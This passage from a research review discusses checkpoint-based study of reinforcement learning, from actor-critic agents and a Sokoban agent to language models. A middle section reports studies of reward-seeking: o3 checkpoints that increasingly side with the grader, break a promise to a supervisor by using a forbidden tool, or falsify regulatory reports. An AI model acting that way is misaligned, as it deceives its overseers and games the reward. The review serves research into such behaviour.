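|---|---|---|
| Value of the chest | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| Value of the first room | 0.7 | 0.375 |
| Advantage of taking the key | +0.2 | −0.125 |
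| Advantage of the side exit | −0.2 | +0.125 |
| Probability of taking the key after one update | 52.5% | 48.4% |

(The last row is for a policy with a single weight and a step size of 1.)

The agent is now good at the locks, but the update makes it less likely to take the key. A bigger batch wouldn't help, because the error comes from the critic's estimate for the chest. The updates will make the agent more likely to take the key only once that estimate passes 0.5, the value of the exit. If each batch closes a tenth of the gap between the estimate and 0.9, this takes five batches. But the critic can learn about the chest only from episodes in which the agent takes the key, and the updates are making those episodes rarer.

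An algorithm that waits for the full return avoids this bias. But full returns are noisy, so many algorithms, including the one that trained Taufeeque and colleagues' Sokoban agent, combine observed rewards with estimates.

The policy also makes the critic's task harder. *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Igl, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) describes three changes the critic has to follow. As the policy improves, it reaches new states and changes the true value of old ones, and the bootstrapped targets shift whenever the critic's own estimates change.

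### Which learns a concept first?

Nanda suggests studying agents during training and is particularly interested in how policy and value networks interact. If the two networks are separate, a researcher can probe both for the same concept at every checkpoint, using the same fixed states. In the key puzzle, the value network might represent "holding the key" before the agent starts to seek the key, or only afterwards.

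The order in which the actor and critic learn a concept wouldn't by itself show that one caused the other to learn it. To test that, a researcher could pair an early actor with a later critic and continue training. If the actor then learns the concept sooner than in a fork that keeps the early critic, the early critic was probably slowing this learning. But the later critic differs from the early one in many ways, so another fork should use the later critic with the concept's direction removed from its activations.

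When the actor and critic share layers, a probe can't show which of them uses a concept. The researcher can instead remove the concept from the shared activations and measure how much the action probabilities and the value estimate each change.

*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) shows that bootstrapping corrects some errors much faster than others, which gives some reason to expect critics to learn general concepts late. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and every estimate is too high by 1. The estimate for the next state is then also too high, so most of the error cancels and the critic is corrected as though it were wrong by only 0.01. If the estimates instead alternate between 1 too high and 1 too low from one state to the next, the measured error is 1.99. The critic therefore learns sharp local differences long before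 it learns what many states have in common.

Lyle and colleagues also measured how far each update generalises. They updated a network on one state at a time and recorded how its predictions for the other states changed. If each update affects only its own state, the resulting table of changes has a high rank, as in a network that memorises each state separately. If all updates have the same effect everywhere, the rank is one.

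They tracked this rank while agents learned Procgen, a set of 16 video games with generated levels. Early in training, the rank was highest in critics that shared no layers with an actor and lowest in the actors. This fits the theory, although the theory strictly covers only a fixed policy and a table of values. But a low rank doesn't show that the actor has learned any particular concept, so the question of order is still open.

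### What separate actors and critics represent

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed comparison of the two in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on Procgen with three algorithms, each in two versions. In one version the actor and critic shared all but their final layers, and in the other they were separate networks.

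The team measured what each network represented using the mutual information between its activations and several quantities. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For example, activations that always reveal which of two equally likely levels the agent is playing carry one bit of information about the level, while activations that reveal nothing about it carry zero.

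These are the results for PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, as changes from the version with shared layers:

| Information in the activations about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is playing | −20% | +35% |
| The reward still to come | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one moment to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

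Garcin and colleagues explain this split with an imaginary agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The actor only has to represent whether the current part is defective. The critic has to represent how many parts are left, because that determines the reward still to come. It can ignore whether the current part is defective, since a good agent earns the same reward for accepting a good part as for rejecting a bad one. If the network kept only what the critic needs, the actor couldn't tell whether to accept or reject the part.

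Extra capacity doesn't explain the benefit of separation, because separate PPO networks outperformed a shared network with four times as many weights. However, the effect of separation on the actor depends on the algorithm. With separate networks, PPO's actor extracted 52.3% of the available level information, down from 65.2%. The share rose from 70.0% to 75.5% for PPG, which periodically trains the actor to predict value too.

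The 37% rise in the PPO actor's information about value is surprising because a separate actor is not trained to predict value, and the critic affects it only through the advantages. Garcin and colleagues asked whether the actor had become better at extracting this information or had received more of it. The actor extracted 90.1% of the value information in its observations, compared with 89.3% when the layers were shared. The margins of error are 4 and 2 percentage points, so a small improvement is possible, but most of the rise came from the observations. The critic had influenced the policy, which then led the agent to situations where its observations contained more information about value.

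This influence can be harmful. When the team gave PPO's critic an extra objective that made its activations reflect differences in value more strongly, the agent collected more observations informative about value but generally played worse.

Garcin and colleagues measured each agent on its own episodes. A checkpoint study could instead test every checkpoint on the same fixed set of states, which would separate changes in the actor itself from the critic's influence on the data.

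All these measurements come from the end of training, so they can't show whether the actor or the critic specialised first. The team promised to release its model checkpoints. If these include intermediate ones, someone could repeat the measurements on them without training new agents.

### The value output of the Sokoban agent

In Taufeeque and colleagues' Sokoban agent, the actor and critic share almost all of the network. A single layer of 256 units takes the output of the last recurrent layer and feeds both the action probabilities and the value estimate.

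Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the value output probably counts the active squares in the path channels, where the agent stores its planned route. They didn't test this, but the rewards make it plausible. The agent earns 10 for solving a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and it loses 0.1 per move. Without discounting, an agent with one box left can expect 10 + 1 − 2 = 9 if it has 20 moves to go, and 8 if it has 30. Each extra square on the route should therefore lower the value estimate by about 0.1.

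A simple count can't fully determine the value estimate, though. A half-built plan has few active squares, so the count would make it look like a short route with a high value. The same could happen in a level that the agent has made unsolvable. The value output must also depend on whether the route is complete, or it will be badly wrong in these cases.

A researcher could track the calculation through training on a fixed set of boards that have one box left and routes of different lengths. At each checkpoint, they would identify the path channels again, count the active squares once the plan has settled, and plot the value estimate against that count. If the suggestion is right, the slope should approach −0.1 as training continues. It should start near zero even if the path channels form early, because an agent that rarely solves a level loses 0.1 per move until time runs out, whatever route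 it has planned.

The slope is only a correlation, since the network could estimate the route's length directly from the board. To test this, the researcher could write a detour into the path channels while leaving the board unchanged. If the value estimate depends on the plan in those channels, it should fall by about 0.1 for each added move.

A forked run could show whether the critic helped to form the plan. Both forks would start from a checkpoint saved before the path channels form. One would train normally, and the other would still train the value output but stop its gradients from changing the shared layers. If the path channels form just as quickly in the second fork, the critic's gradients weren't needed, though its advantage estimates may still have helped.

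### Vestigial organs

Nanda guesses that reinforcement learning leaves many "vestigial organs" in an agent, parts that helped early in training but are now obsolete. He suggests testing this by training a second network to reproduce the finished agent's score for every action, then working out how the copy functions and looking for the same circuits in the original. He expects the main circuits to be similar but the copy to be cleaner, because it never went through the agent's early training.

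Nobody appears to have published this comparison of circuits. Several teams have copied agents into fresh networks, but they compared how well the copies performed.

Igl and colleagues came closest. They first studied image classifiers, whose training data they could control. They began training with wrong labels, changing labels or only part of the dataset, then gradually restored the full, correct data over the first 1,000 of 2,500 passes. The networks reached nearly normal accuracy on the training images, but their accuracy on new images stayed lower. Fresh networks trained to copy these networks' answers on the training images recovered the lost accuracy.

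Igl and colleagues measured how useful the early features were by retraining only the final layer on the correct data. Features that gave about 30% accuracy did little lasting harm, while features that gave about 60% did much more. They conclude that networks keep old features that are good enough to reuse, and call these legacy features.

The finished agent still uses its legacy features, so removing one should make the agent worse, at least until it has learned a replacement. This distinguishes them from vestigial organs in Nanda's sense, whose removal should make no difference.

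Igl and colleagues then applied the same idea to agents by repeatedly replacing the network with a fresh copy during training. This improved results on unseen Procgen levels, and agents learned faster in a simplified Sokoban where they could also pull boxes. Lyle and colleagues made a single copy after training and found that it generalised to new Procgen levels at least as well as the original, and much better in some games.

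These gains don't show that the copies lost any leftovers of early training. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) say in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* that it isn't entirely clear why copies can outperform the original. They found that copies generalise better when they train on more varied states, and that averaging several copies helps further. Neither effect requires the original to contain leftovers.

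### Running the copying test on Sokoban

The Sokoban agent is a good candidate for Nanda's test because researchers know what most of its channels do. The 21 unlabeled channels are the obvious place to look for leftovers, and Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as not very useful. But a channel that isn't useful in the finished agent may never have been useful earlier in training either. To identify a leftover, a researcher would have to ablate the channel in both the finished agent and earlier checkpoints, and look for an equivalent in the copy.

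| Ablation in the finished agent | Ablation in an early checkpoint | Equivalent in the copy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Worse play | No | Vestigial organ |
| No effect | No effect | No | Never useful |
| Worse play | Worse play | No | Legacy feature, or one of several ways to do the same job |
| Worse play | Worse play | Yes | Part of the working circuit |

The copy has to reproduce the value estimate as well as the actions. Otherwise, a channel used only for the value output would be missing from the copy, and ablating it would not affect play, so it could easily be mistaken for a leftover. Igl and colleagues copied both outputs, but Nanda mentions only the action scores in his proposal.

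Several copies trained from different seeds would also be needed. Two networks can solve the same task with different channels, so a channel's absence from one copy means little. A copy can also develop leftovers from its own early training.

### When early training makes later learning harder

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) studied whether early training damages an agent's ability to learn. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, updating one agent 100,000 times on its first 100 data points before resuming normal training. It still hadn't recovered after almost a million further steps of experience.

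In a less extreme test, an agent that made nine updates per step also performed badly. The team gave that agent's stored experience to a fresh agent with the same settings, and the fresh agent learned quickly. The data were good enough, so the problem was in the first agent's network.

Nikishin and colleagues then reset layers to random weights at regular intervals while keeping the stored experience. The scores below are averages of the middle half of results, and the Atari and robot scores use different scales.

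| Algorithm and tasks | Layers reset | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, Atari games | Last of 5 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated robots | All | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots | Last 3 of 7 | 569 | 762 |

The agents usually recovered quickly after a reset because they could relearn from stored experience, and emptying the store made the method much worse. An agent that trains only on its recent games would find it harder to recover. Resets erase useful circuits along with harmful ones, so the improvement doesn't show what was wrong with the old weights.

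In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) called a neuron dormant if its average activation, divided by the average for its layer, was at or below a threshold. In agents that learned Atari games, the share of dormant neurons grew throughout training. It also grew when the agents learned from a fixed dataset, but fell when the targets were fixed too. The main cause therefore seems to be moving targets, which result from bootstrapping.

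Dormant neurons look like good candidates for leftovers of early training, because they usually stayed dormant and removing them didn't affect the agent's performance. But Sokar and colleagues didn't establish what the neurons had done before they became dormant, or whether they had ever belonged to a circuit. A leftover circuit could also remain active without affecting the agent's choices, and a search for dormant neurons would miss it.

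The measure can also count a useful neuron as dormant. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 in the 1% of states where the agent holds a key and 0 everywhere else. Its average is 0.1. If the layer's average is 1, the neuron counts as dormant at a threshold of 0.1, which Sokar and colleagues used in most tests of their remedy. The remedy gives dormant neurons new random input weights and sets their output weights to zero, so it would remove this neuron from its circuit. The remedy still improved performance overall, which suggests that such cases were rare or that the agents relearned what they lost.

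### Recent work on lost plasticity

Researchers now usually call these effects a loss of plasticity. *AltNet* (2025) defines this as the point where further training improves a network less effectively than it would improve a fresh one, and says the precise cause is unknown.

Work from 2026 has not settled what causes plasticity loss. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) derives two mechanisms mathematically, one of which is a weakening of the gradients, and proposes a remedy for that one. Six months later, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues still wrote in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the causal mechanisms had not been clearly identified. They found that the extent of plasticity loss in PPO depends strongly on how widely the policy spreads its actions around its preferred one.

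Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on three control tasks with different amounts of noise. Plasticity loss was greatest early in training. Noise sometimes accelerated it on harder tasks but helped preserve plasticity on easier ones. In the most difficult noisy settings, unstable learning of the value estimate became a bigger problem than gradual plasticity loss.

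The early timing is relevant to circuit formation because the Sokoban agent's winner-takes-all structure also formed early. But these studies measure performance or general properties of neurons, layers and gradients. None of them identifies which circuit failed to form or which older circuit interfered with it.

The Sokoban checkpoints would allow a more direct test. A researcher could set the winner-takes-all kernels to zero at 20 million steps and at 1,000 million steps, resume training from both points, and measure how long the competition between routes takes to return. The learning rate in the original run had halved by the later point, so both resumed runs would need the same rate and fresh optimiser averages. If the kernels recovered much more slowly in the later run, the network would have lost some of its ability to rebuild that circuit. If they never recovered but the agent still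 chose between routes, another part of the network would have taken over their function.

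## Apply the method to language models trained by reinforcement learning

A Sokoban agent starts with random weights, so every circuit in the finished network formed during reinforcement learning. A language model already has many circuits from learning to predict text, including induction heads, before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning may leave an existing circuit unchanged, strengthen it, connect it to something new, or add a new circuit. To tell these apart, a researcher has to compare checkpoints from reinforcement learning with the pretrained model.

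The terms from the key puzzle still apply. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and an episode is one complete answer. A grader scores the answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the grader is a program that checks the result, for example by running unit tests on code.

GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models by reinforcement learning, has no critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

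The model has to produce a behaviour occasionally before training can reinforce it. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls one consequence "rich-get-richer dynamics", and argues that researchers should pay more attention to the checkpoint where reinforcement learning starts.

### Old circuits and new ones

Most developers fine-tune the pretrained model on example answers before they begin reinforcement learning. Comparing the pretrained model with the finished one mixes the effects of both steps, so a researcher also needs the last checkpoint before reinforcement learning.

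As an invented example, a model learns during reinforcement learning to write "wait, that's wrong" after a mistake in its own arithmetic. The pretrained model may already have a part that detects wrong sums, since its training text included teachers correcting pupils. There are four ways the new habit could have arisen:

| Change | Before reinforcement learning | Afterwards | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
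| Reused | The detector triggers a correction whenever a sum is written out | The model writes out more sums | Both checkpoints react alike to the same written sum |
| Strengthened | The detector slightly raises the probability of "wait" | It raises it a lot | Ablating the detector matters at both checkpoints, but more at the later one |
| Rewired | The detector has no effect on "wait" | It raises the probability | A probe finds the detector at both checkpoints, but ablating it matters only at the later one |
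| Added | There is no detector | There is one | A probe finds it only at the later checkpoint |

If each checkpoint writes its own answers, a researcher can easily mistake reuse for one of the other three, because the later checkpoint will correct itself more often even if its detector hasn't changed. The researcher therefore uses a fixed set of prompts with half-written answers as the test states, and compares the probabilities that each checkpoint assigns to the next token.

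### Comparing weights and features

Tsatsos's results suggest that directions often keep their meaning between checkpoints trained from the same pretrained weights. But Tsatsos compared finished models with their originals, so this comparison can't show whether the activations moved away and came back during training.

If the directions match, the researcher can swap parts between checkpoints. Putting one layer's old weights back into the trained model tests whether the change in that layer was necessary for the new habit, and putting its new weights into the old model tests whether the change was sufficient. Neither test requires a complete account of the model. But a layer may work badly with layers from another checkpoint for reasons unrelated to the habit, so the researcher should check that the model's other abilities survive the swap.

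Counting how many weights changed can mislead, because the count depends on rounding. Developers often store working weights in a 2-byte format called bfloat16. Near 0.02, neighbouring numbers in this format are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight has to move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. With a learning rate of 0.000001, Adam typically moves a weight by about 0.000001 per update. Even 60 updates in the same direction could therefore leave the stored weight unchanged, though the more precise copy used in training would have changed 60 times. A small share of changed weights may mean that training changed few weights, or that it moved most of them by very little.

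The share also doesn't measure how important the change is. A handful of weights could connect the error detector to the word "wait", while millions of others change without affecting behaviour.

Feature dictionaries offer a way to compare checkpoints without choosing a concept in advance. A dictionary is a long list of directions, trained so that a few of them at a time add up to approximately the model's activations. To share one between checkpoints A and B, the researcher runs both on the same text and trains a single set of feature strengths fᵢ to reconstruct both sets of activations:

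a_A ≈ Σ fᵢ dᵢ,A  and  a_B ≈ Σ fᵢ dᵢ,B

Each feature i has one strength but two directions, dᵢ,A and dᵢ,B, one for each checkpoint. If both are equally long and point the same way, the checkpoints share the feature. If they point in different directions, the representation has rotated. If dᵢ,A is close to zero, the feature looks new in B.

A feature that looks new may already have existed in A. The training penalises long directions as well as active features, so if a feature is only slightly useful for reconstructing A, training may set dᵢ,A to zero to reduce the penalty. Training a probe for that feature on A is a simple check. The dictionary can also miss rewiring. The error detector could keep exactly the same direction in its own layer while later layers start to respond to it, and only an ablation at both checkpoints would show the difference.

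### A trait that grew during o3's training

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) followed one trait through checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The checkpoints come from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training.

The trait is reward-seeking, which the team defines as how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't detect it when the grader rewards what the developers want, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows the developers then act alike. The team therefore changed the model's beliefs so that it believed the grader's rewards conflicted with what the developers wanted.

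Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well because the model may disbelieve it, or recognise a test and choose whatever it thinks the testers want. So the researchers trained the model on invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides, that treat the preference as fact. The documents describe only what people or graders prefer, never what AI models do, so the model can't copy a described behaviour.

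Another problem, revealed in early trials, is that a model that adopts the grader's preference might be assuming that users share it. The team had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law favors a certain way of writing lists in code. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style.

To rule this out, Højmark and colleagues always gave two authorities opposite preferences. They made two copies of a checkpoint. One learned that the grader prefers double quotes in code and users prefer single quotes, and the other learned the reverse. If R is the rate of double quotes, the measure of reward-seeking is

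Δ = logit R(grader prefers double) − logit R(users prefer double)

where logit p = log(p / (1 − p)). A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. In the terms of a checkpoint study, each pair is a forked run in which only the content of the documents differs.

The team first tested the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that it had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, it found that the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader. The team attributes this mainly to the model, because gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader before the extra training and the user-pleasing version learned its role less thoroughly than the others did. This is plausible, but it means a small gap in the grader's favour doesn't reliably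 show which authority a model was trained to please.

For o3, the team used four checkpoints, from early to late in the run. It compared four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law) on three neutral points of coding style. The team fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of authority pair (six), style (three) and direction (two). Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader trended upwards against each of the other three authorities. The gaps between those three changed comparatively little, though they should have grown too if later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents.

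The rise varied by task, and Højmark and colleagues don't know why. It was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about breaking a promise, but mixed on a set of realistic programming exercises and on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma.

They then replaced coding style with honesty, using an early and a late checkpoint. The model promises a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish the task. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. These are the rates at which each checkpoint broke its promise:

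| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

In a separate task, where the model can falsify regulatory reports, the gap was also small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

The individual rates are harder to interpret than the gaps. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its original rate, probably because both discuss honesty at length. At the late checkpoint, documents saying that the grader rewards finishing barely changed the rate, so the model may already have been acting on a similar belief.

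Reading the model's reasoning would have given a different impression. On the team's tests for reward-seeking, two checkpoints from the run mentioned graders in nearly the same share of transcripts, 30% and 32%. Earlier work on the same run, however, found that such reasoning increased over training, so the trend depends on the test. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario it has been given.

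The study has only four checkpoints for coding style and two for honesty, all from one run, after reinforcement learning had begun. It gives good evidence that the trait grew, but it can't show whether the growth was steady or sudden, how much of the trait the pretrained model had, or whether another run would have produced the same result.

### Why the o3 study doesn't locate a circuit

Højmark and colleagues measured only o3's behaviour. At least three changes inside the network could have produced the larger gap. Reinforcement learning may have created a new representation of what the grader rewards. It may instead have connected a representation from pretraining to the model's choice of action. Or the model may have started to reason about grading in more situations, and so used an existing circuit more often.

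Probing the fine-tuned copies alone wouldn't settle this. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens of documents, and for o3 this training could change every weight, so a representation of the grader in a copy might come from the documents. The researcher would have to look for the representation in the original checkpoints, then test whether removing it from the fine-tuned copies closes the gap.

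Anthropic has published some evidence of this kind from inside a model, which Højmark and colleagues summarise. In Claude Fable 5, linear probes distinguished training environments that are easy to cheat in from those that aren't. This distinction grew over training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. When the researchers steered the activations against the representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

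The steering result shows that the model used the representation, but not whether reinforcement learning created it. To find out, a researcher could apply the probe to the pretrained model and repeat the steering at every checkpoint. If the probe works from the start but steering affects the model's behavior only at later checkpoints, reinforcement learning changed how the model uses a representation it already had.

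Susceptibilities could help researchers choose which layers to examine. Elliott and colleagues define them for changes in the reward as well as in the starting position, so researchers could measure which layers respond when the grader puts slightly more weight on honesty.

### Other models and other runs

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. The study compares two endpoints, but it has a better starting point than the o3 study because its first checkpoint comes from before RLVR.

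The two results don't necessarily conflict. Olmo 3's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the trait, or the documents may have changed its beliefs less effectively. Højmark and colleagues' results also vary a lot between models. They tested two models that others had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On one point of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Still, the Olmo result shows that RLVR doesn't always increase reward-seeking enough for this method to detect.

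Runs of the same model can also diverge. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, 60 times for 600 steps each. The model scored its own answers from 0 to 9 and received that score as its reward. Zhong asked for the score neutrally in half the runs, and in the other half told the model that it could use the score to shape itself. Zhong tested every run on 62 new prompts every 50 steps, giving a series of 12 checkpoints per run.

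All the runs started from the same weights and used the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting models were very different. Some claimed to have feelings, one called itself the Guardian Angel of China, and another gave itself "a full Band 10/10". Self-scoring probably exaggerates the divergence, because when a model drifts, its grader changes too, so runs with a fixed grader should have more in common. Even so, it would be unwise to treat the history of a single run as that of the training method.

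### Predicting which traits spread

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to use the checkpoint before reinforcement learning to forecast behaviour after it. A behaviour's frequency at that checkpoint helped to predict its later frequency, but some behaviours changed dramatically. The forecasts improved when the researchers added each behaviour's selective advantage, g, which is how much more reward it earns than the alternatives, measured in standard deviations of reward within a group of answers.

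They borrowed the replicator equation from population genetics. Let L be the log-odds of the share of answers that show the behaviour. In the simplest version of the equation, each batch of training changes L by a constant amount:

L_next = L + κη · g

Here κη is a learning constant for the training recipe. The researchers fitted it to a single run and compared predicted and actual reward gains across 318 runs. With the same constant and measurements from before the first update, the equation also predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions.

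The equation helps in interpreting a curve of checkpoints. In an invented example, habit A starts at 10% and gains 0.01 in log-odds per batch, while habit B starts at 0.1% and gains 0.03.

| Batches | Habit A | Habit B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 23% | 2% |
| 200 | 45% | 29% |
| 300 | 69% | 89% |

Habit B was present from the start and its log-odds rose at a constant rate, although it seems to emerge between batches 100 and 300. A test of 100 answers from the first checkpoint would probably have missed it. Plotting log-odds instead of percentages turns both curves into straight lines. A sharp bend in such a line would be a better reason to look for a new circuit, though the line can also bend because the habit's advantage has changed.

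*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, presents a more formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and they checked it on several training pipelines and models. One prediction is that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

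The replicator equation shows why this might happen. Let a run have 1,000 batches, and let any useful habit gain 0.01 in log-odds from each batch where it helps. A trick that works in only one environment starts at 10% there. A general strategy of working out what the grader wants starts at 0.01% everywhere. If all 1,000 batches come from one environment, both gain 10 in log-odds, and the trick ends far ahead. If the batches are divided equally among ten environments, each trick gains only 1 and reaches 23% in its own environment. The general strategy still gains 10 and reaches 69%. (This leaves out direct competition between the two, which would make the lead of the winner larger.)

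An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar hypothesis with a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied the training had to be for it to become dominant. On a log-log plot, the variety needed and the initial frequency of reward-seeking formed roughly a straight line.

Counting behaviour can't fully test this prediction, because a model that had learned fifty separate tricks for fifty environments might behave much like one with a single general strategy. The difference should be visible inside the checkpoints. A researcher could start two runs from the same model with equal compute, training one on a few environments and the other on many. At each checkpoint, the researcher would find the direction that represents the grader's preferences in coding tasks and remove it. This should also reduce grader-following in unrelated tasks if the strategy is general,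 but have little effect there if the model relies on separate tricks. If van der Weij and colleagues are right, the effect on unrelated tasks should grow faster in the run with many environments.

### What carries over from small agents

Fixed test states also work well for language models, and probes may work better than in small agents because the directions change less. The o3 study shows that forked runs work too, but training 36 copies of each of four checkpoints for about 20 million tokens per copy adds 2.9 billion tokens of training.

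Explaining the trained agent first is much harder for a language model. Taufeeque and colleagues could inspect all 96 channels of their Sokoban network, but nobody has a complete account of even a small modern language model. Progress measures are therefore available only for the few circuits that researchers have already worked out. For anything else, researchers can realistically aim to study one narrow choice, such as whether to keep a promise, and find the layers that affect it. They can then tell when those layers changed during training, but not what the layers compute.

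The other obstacle is access to checkpoints, which few laboratories publish from the middle of reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues could study o3 because their team included OpenAI staff. Outsiders can compare an open model like Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning, or train a smaller model themselves. The working weights of a 2-billion-parameter model take up about 4 GB, so saving 12 checkpoints from each of 60 runs would require about 2.9 TB. Those checkpoints would be enough to study how often a circuit forms and whether it forms at the same point in each run, which nobody can learn from a single run of a frontier model.

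## Test the findings and judge which to believe

Checkpoints record what happened in one training run. Researchers have to change something, either inside a saved network or in training restarted from it, to find out why it happened. They also need more runs to learn whether it usually happens.

### Repeat the final tests at earlier checkpoints

The easiest test is to take the ablations and steering that worked on the finished agent and repeat them on earlier checkpoints. Elliott and colleagues did this with the mouse, steering it both early in its final stage and at the end. The two Sokoban teams didn't repeat their interventions this way. Taufeeque and colleagues intervened only on trained networks and measured kernel weights at earlier checkpoints. Bush and colleagues steered the finished agent but used only probes and extra thinking time on their 50 checkpoints.

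*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) repeated a test for induction heads on an early checkpoint of the language model OLMo 1B. After 10 billion tokens, or 0.3% of training, the test already identified two of the final three heads. Heads that join the circuit late often score near the test's threshold, so the third may have been partly formed by then.

Steering strength needs to be calibrated separately for early checkpoints, because the right strength can change during training. Bush and colleagues found that adding a plan direction too weakly left the finished agent's plan unchanged, while adding it too strongly seemed to push the network into states it never normally reaches. If a layer's activations have a typical length of 10 in the finished agent and 2 at an early checkpoint, an added vector of length 3 is less than a third as long as the finished agent's activations but longer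 than the early checkpoint's. It is safer to try several strengths at every checkpoint, with random directions of the same length as a control.

Ablation can also mislead when several parts do the same job. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a small transformer with eight heads in its second layer. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and removing any other head made almost no difference. But the strongest head could reach 98% accuracy with the other seven switched off.

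The Sokoban agent has six box-down channels, so it may have similar backups. If ablating one channel has less effect at later checkpoints, that channel may have decayed, or others may have learned to perform its function. Testing the channel with the others ablated would distinguish these two explanations.

### Swap parts between checkpoints

A swap tests whether a change in one part accounts for a change in behaviour. Suppose a researcher exchanges the winner-takes-all kernels between Sokoban checkpoints at 8 million and 32 million steps, then counts how often the agent settles on one of two equally good routes. These results are invented:

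| Rest of the network | Kernels from 8 million | Kernels from 32 million |
|---|---|---|
| From 8 million | 20% | 22% |
| From 32 million | 30% | 80% |

Putting the old kernels into the later network lowers the figure from 80% to 30%, so the later agent needs the new ones. But putting the new kernels into the earlier network hardly helps, so something else had to change too, perhaps the channels that represent the routes. A researcher who tried only the first swap would credit the kernels with the whole improvement.

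Swapping parts between two checkpoints also requires both to store information in the same places. Singh and colleagues took the first layer from a finished network, froze it and trained a new second layer on top. The second layer learned much faster when the finished network had started from the same random weights as the new one. First layers from two other seeds performed the same function but apparently passed on the information along different directions. Swaps are therefore most reliable within a single run. Exchanging an equal number of unrelated kernels is a good control.

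### Hold a part fixed while training continues

Ablations and swaps show what a checkpoint uses, but to learn whether one part helped another to form, researchers have to intervene during training. Singh and colleagues did this by clamping, which means fixing some activations at ideal values throughout training and watching how the rest of the network develops.

Their network saw sequences such as "A 0 B 1 A", where the letters stand for images and the numbers for labels, and had to answer 0. It first reached a plateau at 50% accuracy, choosing equally between the two labels in the sequence. Then it improved quickly to 99.99%.

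A toy version with three numbers explains the plateau. Let a, b and c start at 0.1, and let training push their product towards 1 by reducing ½(1 − abc)². The push on a is bc(1 − abc), so it depends on how far b and c have already grown:

| Clamped at 1 | Initial push on a |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 |
| c | 0.1 |
| b and c | 0.9 |

With nothing clamped, all three numbers grow slowly until they are large enough to speed up each other's growth. Clamping b and c removes this plateau, and a approaches 1 smoothly.

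The transformer behaved similarly. An induction circuit needs a first-layer head that copies information from the previous token, a second-layer head that finds the match, and a way to copy the matching label to the output.

| Clamped | Left to learn | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| First layer | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 |
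| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth fall |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth fall |

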